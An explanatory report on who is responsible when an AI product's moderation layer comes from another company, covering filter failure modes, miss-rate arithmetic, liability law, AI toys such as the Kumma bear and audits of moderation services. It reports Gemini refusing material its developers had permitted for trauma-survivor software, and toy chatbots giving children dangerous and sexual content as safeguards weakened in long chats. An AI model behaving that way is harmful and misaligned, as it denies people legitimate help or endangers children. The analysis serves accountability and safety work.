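# Who is responsible when an AI application's safety layer comes from another company

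## How AI applications are assembled and where responsibility can go missing

An AI application that tutors children or handles a shop's returns is rarely the work of one company. The application company, which combines the parts and offers the finished product to users, usually rents its language model from a model provider, a company that trains such models and lets others build on them. It may also take a moderation filter from a second supplier and run everything on the servers of a third. The filter is a safety layer, meaning any part outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks, changes or reports them. A company that supplies a safety layer is a safety vendor, and the finished product is a composed system. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) notes that even simple AI systems often depend on such networks of companies.

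When a composed system hurts somebody, the questions are which company owes that person something and how the companies then divide the loss. An accountability gap exists where harm occurs and no company has to explain it, correct it or pay for it, or where the only company that has to could not have prevented it. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in computing, where so many people contribute to a program that none of them is held to blame. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that these people used to work for one organisation, which might have bought in some finished components. Now they often work for several organisations, each of which keeps running and controlling its own part after the sale.

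### One message through a composed system

Take an invented homework app for schoolchildren. A pupil types: which cleaning products should you never mix, and why?

The application company's software gets the message first. It attaches a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the pupil never sees ("answer for a twelve-year-old"), and sends the message to an input filter. If the filter is the one that OpenAI offers developers for free, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag, according to OpenAI's guide. The application company writes the rule that determines whether the message is stopped. For example, if the score for "illicit", which covers advice on committing illegal acts, is 0.3 and the rule is "stop at 0.5", the message goes forward. The model then writes an answer, an output filter scores it, the application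 shows or withholds it, and a log stores some part of the process.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What that company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application and system prompt | Application company | Who may use the product, what instructions the model gets, which checks run |
| Input and output filters | Safety vendor (sometimes the model provider) | Which categories exist, how the filter learns them, when it raises its own flag |
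| Model | Model provider | Training, built-in refusals, when a new version replaces an old one |
| Action after a flag | Application company | Block, rewrite, send to a human reviewer, or do nothing |
| Log | Application company, with suppliers keeping their own records | What to store, and for how long |

In a filter like this, the vendor sets the score at which the flag turns to "yes", but the application company can ignore the flag and set its own cut-offs on the raw scores. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user complained that developers who want to adjust the flag's cut-offs have to guess because OpenAI does not publish them. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

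Real arrangements can be longer. Mozilla.ai offers developers a ready-made wrapper around OpenAI's filter, described on its *OpenAI Moderation* page. Using the wrapper adds another organisation between the application company and the people who trained the filter.

### Five kinds of failure

A harmful answer can reach the pupil because the safety vendor's filter scored it too low, because the application company set the cut-off too high, or because the vendor never offered to check that kind of content. In all three cases, the vendor can look responsible. OpenAI's filter does not classify audio, and several of its categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text. An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories, which a careless programmer could easily take to mean that the image was checked and found safe.

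A safety layer may also harm people by blocking what it should let through. Google lets developers adjust the safety filters on its Gemini models for sensitive uses. According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, those settings appeared to stop working after an update in May 2025. Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, had built software that let survivors of sexual violence record what had happened to them and turn it into structured reports for legal purposes. After the update, the model refused such material even though Darcy's settings explicitly allowed it. Therapists and social workers told him that the software was cutting people off in the middle of intake interviews. Another developer's app, for people with post-traumatic stress, began telling users that their experiences were too explicit to process. Google supplied both the model and the filter, so there was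 no second supplier to blame, but the application companies still could not fix the problem themselves.

The same episode shows that a supplier can change its part without notice. Developers had tied their products to a version of Gemini with a date in its name, expecting it not to change. In the forum thread *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, one developer objected that Google had silently redirected requests for that version to a newer model, but conceded that Google's policy for "preview" versions technically allowed this. OpenAI's filter presents a milder form of the problem. The company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that customers who set their own cut-offs may need to recalibrate them. A cut-off of 0.5 that once worked can become wrong after an upgrade, even if nobody at the application company has changed it.

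An application can show a harmful answer even when the filter has flagged it. When a developer asks OpenAI for an answer and moderation scores in one request, OpenAI's guide warns that the model "still generates normally", so the flagged answer arrives with its flag and the application has to hold it back. The check can also fail and return an error instead of a score. OpenAI's sample code halts the program in that case, but an application without those lines may treat a failed check as a pass. Streaming, which shows an answer word by word as the model writes it, creates a related problem because the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, when the user has already read it.

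The last failure can happen even when every part works, because each company assumes that another does the checking. The model provider expects its customers to add filters suited to their users. The safety vendor expects the customer to tune the cut-offs and test the result. The application company assumes the testing is done because it bought from two reputable suppliers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute that follows. The downstream company blames a change the supplier made, the supplier blames the way the customer integrated the product, and the injured person is sent from one support desk to the next.

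Most of these failures look the same to a user who has just read something harmful. Telling them apart requires a log of the filter's scores, the cut-offs in force at the time, the versions of the filter and model, and what the application did next. In one respect, this is easier with a bought filter than with other AI from outside the company. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the contributions to an AI product to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because once a company has retrained another's model on its own data, nobody can cleanly separate what each side put in. A filter that sits outside the model stays separate, so its verdicts can be logged, and when there is no log, it is usually because a company chose not to keep one.

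### The miss rate that counts

Suppliers tend to describe their parts one at a time, and it is tempting to multiply the figures. For a system that checks the model's answers, the correct sum is:

P(harm reaches user) = P(model produces it) × P(filter misses it, given that the model produced it)

In a hypothetical example, if 2% of a model's answers are harmful and the filter misses 10% of those, then out of a million answers, 20,000 are harmful and 2,000 (0.2%) reach users.

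The result depends on the condition "given that the model produced it". The vendor measured its 10% miss rate on a test set of harmful texts that it put together itself. The application needs the miss rate on the harmful answers that this model gives to these users, which may be a very different collection. Suppose harmful text is either blatant or veiled, and the filter misses 5% of the blatant and 55% of the veiled. A test set that is 90% blatant gives the advertised 10%. But the model provider has already trained the model to refuse blatant requests, so perhaps 90% of the harmful answers it still produces are veiled. The filter then misses half of them, and 1% of all answers reach the user as harm, five times the rate calculated from the suppliers' figures, although neither supplier has misreported anything. If the filter misses exactly the cases that the model gets wrong, the second term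 rises to 1 and the result to 2%, the same as with no filter.

Overlap of this kind is more likely when the filter and the model learned from similar material. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the company built its current line of filters on GPT-4o, one of its own chat models. An application company that buys both its filter and its chat model from OpenAI therefore has a reason to ask whether they share blind spots, which would take testing to establish.

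The formula also assumes that the application blocks every flagged answer. If it shows a fifth of them because nobody acts on the flags, the share of harmful answers that reach the user rises from 10% to 28% (the 10% the filter misses, plus a fifth of the 90% it catches), and harm reaches the user in 0.56% of all answers. If the application streams its answers and the filter scores them only at the end, the user sees each answer before the filter can flag it, and the figure returns to 2%.

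Neither supplier can work this out alone. The model provider can estimate the first term, but only from its own tests, which don't include the homework app's system prompt or its twelve-year-old users. The safety vendor can estimate a miss rate, but not for this model's output in the homework app, which it may never have seen. Cobbe and colleagues make the general point that statistical guarantees may no longer hold when companies combine their systems, partly because each company may have evaluated its component against a different idea of the threat. Only the application company has the combined traffic, but its record of flags leaves out the misses, so somebody has to read a random sample of unflagged answers. If 0.2% of unflagged answers are harmful, a sample of ten thousand would contain about twenty harmful ones. A four-person app company probably won't pay for that much reading, though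 a bank could.

### What each company can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who else is involved or where the data goes. Its knowledge is partial even within the horizon, because a provider often does not know what its customers use the service for, and customers usually have no access to the model or to details of its training and testing.

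Many laws and guidelines rely on risk assessment, which requires knowing how a technology was made and the setting in which people use it. In many supply chains no single company knows both, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that risk management suits these chains at all. They suggest ways to push the horizon back, such as tracking data as it moves between companies or requiring providers to find out who their customers are, but they admit that some of these measures reach only a step or two further.

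The argument holds for the company that makes the homework app, which deals directly with the model provider and the safety vendor and so has both well within its horizon. It is weaker for the two suppliers. They are two steps from each other and may have no contract or contact and know nothing about each other's product, although the second term of the formula depends on how their products interact. *Position is Power* (2025) extends the point to system prompts, where several companies in a chain can each add instructions to the same model but see only their own.

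Suppliers sometimes choose not to pass on what they know about risks to companies further down the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says this is most likely due to commercial confidentiality. A contract can require a supplier to disclose this information. Other risks arise only from how the parts interact, and no supplier could have disclosed those because none knew of them.

### How engineers draw the boundary

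In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked what people who build AI regard as their job. They interviewed 27 people, including machine learning engineers, research scientists, system integrators and project managers. The participants came from eight companies, ranging from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, three universities and six open-source projects, across four continents. All but one were men. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment and referrals, and talked to most of them for about an hour.

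Participants readily agreed that AI can do harm, but they nearly always saw dealing with it as the job of someone else in the chain. One, who worked far from any finished product, compared the work to making the machines that make pipe, which somebody else turns into a gun barrel: "I don’t know how I stop [harm], because I didn’t make the gun." An engineer who assembled machine-translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility on the client who deploys the service. Even a technical lead nearer the end user, at a company selling virtual-reality software to defence clients, was glad to have programme managers as a buffer against customers and wanted to be out of those conversations altogether.

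Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand how anyone else's part works. Modularity has been standard since the 1970s and has real advantages, but it also leads engineers to believe that whatever lies outside their module is rightly someone else's concern. Contractors tended to end up with the ethics paperwork. Growth made the problem worse. One participant knew every current client but expected to lose track of them once there were ten thousand.

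This habit has exceptions. One team had removed parts of its tools that would have made it too easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?). One company dropped a customer after press reports of unethical use. In such cases, concern for reputation or plain discomfort led people to take responsibility that the division of labour had not assigned to them.

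*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* draws on interviews with 27 volunteers, some recruited through one another, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews took place before the paper first appeared in September 2022 (it was last revised in June 2023), so they predate the rush to build on chatbots, and they were not about moderation filters. Still, a bought filter fits the outlook in these interviews fairly well, because it makes handling harm the job of one more component with its own supplier.

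### Why companies buy safety anyway, and from whom

Buying safety from another company is often sensible. Specialisation lowers costs, and Hopkins, Cen and colleagues regard the growth of AI supply chains as a sign of a maturing industry. Moderation benefits particularly from scale. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports better accuracy than the company's previous filter across forty languages. It also reports that 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier version's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The measure rewards finding such text without raising false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The homework app's makers could not assemble anything comparable, and would be starting from zero in most of the forty languages. Even a well-funded filter, though, can be far from perfect, as these scores show. Large companies also choose outside filters.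 A forum post titled *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* names the writing assistant Grammarly and the voice-synthesis company ElevenLabs as users of OpenAI's filter in their own products.

Another argument for buying the filter from a company other than the model provider is that a company with different data and staff is less likely to make the same mistakes. The low figure of 0.2% depends on the filter catching what the model gets wrong.

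Companies that build applications from other companies' components depend on those suppliers, and there are not many of them. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. Among the 1,204 companies with documented ties concerning AI models, the best-connected tenth held 84.6% of the ties. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic had the most supply relationships.

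The count includes each relationship once, whatever its size, so a small trial can count as much as a billion-dollar contract. Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. But they started their searches from 36 large model providers, which makes those 36 likely to appear at the centre and could overstate concentration. The extraction seems sound. Of 50 relationships checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. They give concentration figures for computing hardware, data and models but none for moderation services, so the concentration of the market for filters remains unmeasured.

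Concentration affects responsibility because it shapes the terms of sale. A provider with thousands of customers depends little on any one of them, but a customer's whole product may depend on the provider. Cobbe and colleagues observe that providers use this position to reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming liability for what happens through its use. Nissenbaum had noticed software vendors doing something similar in the 1990s, but those vendors sold their programs on disks and could not replace part of a customer's product after the sale.

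### Three routes to liability

Suppose the homework app tells a pupil to mix two cleaners, and the pupil breathes in the gas. There are three main legal routes to compensation, though the details vary by country.

A contract claim is based on a broken promise, and generally only the parties to an agreement can bring one against each other. The family may therefore have a contract claim against the application company, through its terms of use, but hardly ever against the safety vendor. The application company's contracts with its suppliers largely determine what it can recover from them later.

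A negligence claim does not require a contract. The family must show that a company owed the pupil a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people), that it breached this duty, and that the breach caused the injury. In principle, they could bring this claim against a supplier they have never heard of. But a court would first have to accept that a company selling filters to businesses owes a duty of care to a child at the end of the supply chain. The family would then have to prove what the supplier did wrong, using evidence that lies beyond the accountability horizon.

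Product liability covers damage caused by defective products. In many legal systems it is strict, which means the family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Whether software counts as a product has long been contested.

Regulatory duties differ from all three. A company owes them under public law, an authority enforces them, and a breach can lead to a fine or an order to change the product before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act, for example, assigns duties to a company according to its role in the chain. A company can breach a regulatory duty without owing damages, and any fine goes to public funds rather than toward the pupil's medical bills. In Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues' terms, regulation aims mostly at prevention and a damages claim at reparation.

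Proposals for closing the accountability gap differ in how many facts must be established before anyone is held responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* favours allocating responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fair, but the facts it requires tend to be scattered across a composed system. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability, or for enterprise liability, which places losses on the business as a whole. An injured person would then have much less to prove, but a company that could not have prevented the harm might have to pay. Whether that company ultimately bears the loss depends on recourse, the right of a company that has paid compensation to recover some or all of it from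 another.

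## The Kumma teddy bear: an adult model in a children's toy

The homework app is invented, but FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sells a similar product called Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear with a microphone and speaker inside. It sends a child's words over the internet to a chat model and reads the answer aloud. When the bear first drew attention in 2025, that model was OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner changed the settings. GPT-4o also ran in ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer to children under 13. FoloToy was the application company, and OpenAI was the model provider.

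The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys for its fortieth annual report on dangerous toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes what the group could learn about each toy and how well it behaved in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

| Toy | Price and advertised age | Chat model | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
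| Kumma (FoloToy) | $99, no age given | GPT-4o by default, others on request | Became sexually explicit |
| Grok (Curio; unrelated to xAI's model) | $99, ages 3–12 | Unclear; the fine print names OpenAI and Perplexity | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 (Miko) | $199, ages 5–10 | Not disclosed | Remembered a few prompts at most |
| Robot MINI (sold by Little Learners) | $97, no age given | Advertised as ChatGPT | Could not stay online long enough to test |

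The filters are harder to identify than the models. All three working toys had guardrails. The term is loose and covers anything that keeps a chatbot to suitable subjects, from a line in the system prompt to a separate filter. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy companies were using OpenAI's moderation tools, or whether OpenAI required them to. Kumma may have relied only on GPT-4o's training and whatever instructions FoloToy gave it.

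Miko may take its chat model from one company and its safety layer from another. Its website describes a sister toy as running on "GPT", while a case study published by Google seems to imply that its Gemini model helps provide the guardrails for Miko's products.

### What the bear said

PIRG's researchers asked the toys where to find dangerous things in the house. Kumma, running GPT-4o, told them where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When the researchers switched the bear to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and asked how to light a match, it explained the steps in order and then warned them never to play with matches alone. Miko 3 did better overall, but it also told the researchers where to find matches and plastic bags when they set the user's age to five.

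A general-purpose moderation filter would probably have let most of these answers through, because telling an adult that the knives are in the kitchen drawer is fine. Lighting a match is legal, so OpenAI's "illicit" category would not apply. Whatever filter it had installed, FoloToy would have needed rules written with small children in mind to catch such answers.

General filters do screen for sexual content. Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to deflect questions about sex or refer the user to an adult. In longer conversations, Kumma on GPT-4o stopped doing so. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear explained the idea, listed varieties and asked which the user would like to explore. In other exchanges, it brought up sexual role-play between teachers and students, and between parents and children, without prompting on those themes.

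OpenAI had already acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, saying that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions as parts of the model's safety training wore off. Companion toys encourage long interactions. Miko 3 avoided the problem partly because its memory was so poor that almost every question started a new conversation. A toymaker that tested Kumma with only a few isolated questions would have thought it much safer than it was.

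Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask these questions in the same way, and that a toy may answer the same question differently each time. Their tests show what adults could get the bear to say, but not how often it would say such things to a four-year-old.

### The suspension and the return to sale

PIRG asked OpenAI for its position on other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content. It said it also gives developers some tools to detect harmful content and monitors its own services for violations. By this account, OpenAI set the rules and watched for violations, while FoloToy was responsible for moderating the bear. Yet FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

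Within a week of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* noted the following month that OpenAI had not disclosed the terms of the suspension. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. By December 2025 Kumma was back on sale, and when PIRG retested it, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks.

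It is unclear which model the bear was using by then. FoloToy reportedly moved it to Coze, a chatbot-building platform owned by ByteDance, which also owns TikTok. But Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that in March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Landymore also suggests it may have been using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though GPT-5.1 was not one of them. Parents who bought a Kumma that spring had no reliable way to find out which company's model it used.

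### How a toymaker gets a model

If FoloToy did open a second account, it would not have been hard. For *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, published in March 2026, PIRG's researchers applied for developer accounts, which application companies use to pay for access to a model. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than fifteen minutes.

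PIRG also found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading AI models, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Some of those advertisements may be false, as FoloToy's may have been, so the number of toys that use these models could be lower. It could also be higher if other makers don't name their supplier.

The providers are much stricter about who may use their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it allows several children's toymakers to build on them and had announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie. Google forbids developers to use its models in products intended for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys advertised as running on Gemini.

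A provider could reasonably have two sets of rules, barring small children from its own chatbot while allowing a careful toymaker to build something for them. The toymaker can restrict the subjects, add a filter tuned for six-year-olds and give parents an off switch, none of which a general chatbot has by default. But this justification depends on the toymaker adding such protections, and four of the five sign-up processes did not even establish that there was a toymaker. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both PIRG reports, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who says they are making a product for children.

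Anthropic's question would produce such a list, although only from applicants who answer honestly. Asking them is still useful, because a small, well-meaning company may never have considered that a model's safeguards can wear off during a long conversation. A provider that knows it is dealing with a toymaker can warn it about this, or ask to see test results before the toy goes on sale.

### The toys a year later

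Testers also found problems with other AI toys. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed a group of them. More than a quarter of the toys' responses were unsuitable for children and included material about drugs, sex and risky activities, according to Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) gives examples. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a reminder to be safe. A toy called Bondu told a tester where to find unsafe objects and chemicals at home. It advised asking a grown-up before touching sharp things but did not treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm. Common Sense Media (2026) advised against any AI toys for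 children aged five and under, and recommended extreme caution for those aged six to twelve.

PIRG's next annual report, *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, covered seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported mixed results. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, told them where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. Both toys also gave sexually explicit answers, and their safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, much as Kumma's had the year before.

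The Alilo bunny gave sexually explicit answers for a second year, although the company had said after PIRG's 2025 tests that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Kumma, by contrast, now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. FoloToy had evidently made a change that worked, but outsiders cannot tell whether it was a different model, a new filter or a better system prompt, so other toymakers cannot copy it.

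Different testers have had different results with Miko 3. Its maker told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that PIRG's 2026 report had named Miko as the platform with the most consistent guardrails. The same model of toy had suggested the roof ten months earlier. Miko may have fixed the fault in between, or PIRG may not have asked that question. The company also says that its toy outperforms leading general-purpose models on its own child-safety tests, but this is a rather weak comparison because the makers of those models mostly don't let young children use them.

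### What cutting off a developer fixes

OpenAI can fairly say its system worked in the Kumma case. It had a rule, offered tools that would have helped FoloToy comply, and cut FoloToy off within days of learning of the violation. It told PIRG in 2026 that the same rules apply to every developer and that it runs automated classifiers on traffic to help prevent the use of its services to harm minors.

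OpenAI learned of the violation from PIRG. The researchers' sexual conversations with Kumma, some up to an hour long, ran on a model that OpenAI hosts. Either OpenAI's checks did not flag the conversations, or they flagged them and OpenAI took no action until the report came out. Cross complains that AI companies without a child-safe version of their own chatbot leave child safety to "unvetted third parties". The Kumma case supports at least the claim that these third parties are unvetted.

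OpenAI has some defense even here. The people talking to Kumma were adults, and a discussion of kink between an adult and a chatbot doesn't necessarily break any rule. A model provider sees only text and usually has no way of knowing that it will come out of a teddy bear. But the provider could ask customers at sign-up whether the model will be used in a toy, and it could look for system prompts that tell the model to play a child's toy. Adding a question to a form is much less work than testing every toy, which nobody expects OpenAI to do.

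Cutting off a developer has an advantage over an ordinary product recall, in which a toy with a loose magnet, for example, stays dangerous until somebody takes it away from the child. A bear that depends on a remote model loses access to it as soon as the provider closes the developer's account, so the suspension could reach bears that FoloToy had already sold.

OpenAI could not control all of the bears' answers, though, because owners could choose other companies' models. The step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, for instance, came from Mistral Large. If FoloToy did move to Coze, OpenAI's policies and monitoring stopped applying to the bear, and ByteDance or FoloToy would have to replace any protection OpenAI had given. Closing an account also does not tell families what their children may have heard, refund the $99 or compensate a child who came to harm.

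Kumma improved after the suspension, and the threat of losing a supplier may be part of the reason. But FoloToy was also facing bad publicity and had stopped selling its toys, so it is hard to say how much the threat mattered. The Alilo bunny suggests that bad publicity alone is not always enough, but two toys are too few to be sure.

### Retailers and legislatures step in

By late 2026 the pressure had moved to retailers. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled products that PIRG had flagged. On 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children until independent tests showed that the toys were safe. The group had found more than fifty AI toys on Amazon's American site.

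Amazon went further in early December and removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified in testing, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*. One was a plush cat that had described historical atrocities in graphic detail to NBC's testers. Brands selling AI toys on Amazon now need advance approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys for children that lack the certification it requires. Both retailers therefore require checks before sale, a step missing from most of the model providers' sign-up processes. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Giella that it was unclear how Amazon would decide which toys to approve, and that a few had slipped through. Fairplay said that eBay had not taken similar action.

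California has temporarily banned the toys. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), nobody may make or sell a toy that includes a "companion chatbot", or offer one to a retailer, until the section expires on 1 January 2031. Amazon has said it will not sell these toys in California once the law applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

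The ban defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that an earlier version covered children under 18 but depended on what the manufacturer had designed or intended. Many of the Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. The word "marketed" will make it harder for a seller to escape the ban with a setting like that.

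To count as a companion chatbot, a product must be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. A toymaker might argue that a robot with no memory from one prompt to the next cannot sustain a relationship. In 2025, Miko 3 had almost no memory between prompts, but it also told PIRG's researchers that it was their "friend and companion", which would weaken the argument.

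The ban applies to whoever makes or sells the toy. On a plain reading, OpenAI could have supplied the model for Kumma in 2027 without breaking this section, while FoloToy and any shop selling the bear would be in breach. The bill extends the remedies in the existing chatbot law to toys. Under that law, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, anyone injured as a result of a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Because selling the toy would itself be the violation, they would have to connect the sale to their injury, but would not have to show whether the model, the filter or the cut-off had failed.

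New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under, starting on 22 February 2027. Each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). An earlier Assembly version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined an "operator" as anyone who "operates or provides" an AI companion in a children's toy. That definition might have covered a model provider.

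The federal government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. In March 2026 two senators asked the agency to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were marketing unsuitable AI toys to parents, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* also mentions a federal bill on AI toys and a Maryland bill that failed.

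The main objection to California's approach is that it treats every toymaker alike. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban applies regardless of a manufacturer's safety measures, and so discourages investment in making the toys safer. A company that had paid for a good children's filter would gain nothing from it in California before 2031. (EU law raises a different question, whether a toy's filter counts as a "safety component".) But a rule that exempted well-protected toys would need an agreed test to identify them, and the test would have to last longer than a few questions, because Kumma did fairly well for the first ten minutes.

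## Bought moderation services: what tests of them have found

Moderation services are easier to test than toys because a researcher can send a service thousands of texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. This gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the service flags. A buyer can usually lower one rate only by raising the other.

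### What the cut-off does

Suppose the homework app receives 10,000 messages in a week, and 100 of them are harmful. The app blocks every message that the filter scores at or above the cut-off. With invented figures, three possible cut-offs might work out like this:

| Cut-off | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 99 | 9,801 |
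| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 297 | 9,603 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8,910 |

Each row is a confusion table, which counts right and wrong decisions on harmful and harmless messages. Every row uses the same filter. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 stops 15 more harmful messages but blocks 693 more harmless ones, or about 46 for every extra harmful message stopped. A company selling to twelve-year-olds might accept that. The Brisbane developer whose software is for survivors of sexual violence would want a much more permissive setting, since much of what his users wrote would trigger a filter.

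The same table shows why a vendor's figures may not hold in an application. At a cut-off of 0.5, the app blocks 377 messages, of which only 80 (21%) are harmful. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, 96% of the same filter's flags would be correct at the same cut-off. Harmful messages are much rarer in the app, so most of the messages it blocks are false alarms.

A score of 0.9 rather than 0.7 usually means only that the filter is more confident, not that the text is worse. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind a comment-scoring service called Perspective, tells its customers this. Perspective's scores are also based on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this is not true of any real collection of text.

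A buyer can use two cut-offs instead of one. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests this arrangement with a filter model called Jev, which blocks high-scoring questions and admits low-scoring ones. For questions in between, the chat model writes an answer and Jev checks that instead. The pupil's question about which cleaning products never to mix might well score in between, and Jev would then check an answer that gives a sensible safety tip. The second check takes extra computing.

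### Five million queries to five services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services on hate speech: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million queries, drawn from four collections of labelled English text. Civil Comments (50,000 texts) contains longer comments with mostly explicit abuse, and HateXplain (14,000) contains short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, or SBIC (33,000), and ToxiGen (7,800) concentrate on stereotypes and implied hate. A language model wrote part of ToxiGen.

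Each cell below gives the miss rate first and the false-alarm rate second.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% | 25% / 13% | 52% / 7% |
| Google | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% | 22% / 50% | 36% / 39% |
| Microsoft | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% | 42% / 32% | 64% / 16% |
| OpenAI | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% | 53% / 9% | 33% / 6% |
| Perspective | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% | 55% / 22% | 75% / 1% |

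(OpenAI's figures for ToxiGen don't add up. Those two error rates imply that it judged about 81% of the texts correctly, but the audit puts its accuracy at 70%, so at least one number is wrong.)

No service in this table is best overall. Amazon's is excellent on long, explicit comments but misses half the hateful texts in ToxiGen. Google's misses little explicit hate because it flags most texts, including 77% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. All of the services miss some implied hate. For example, a racist sentence in ToxiGen, that the melanin in people's skin is directly correlated with their worth, contains no slur for a filter to catch.

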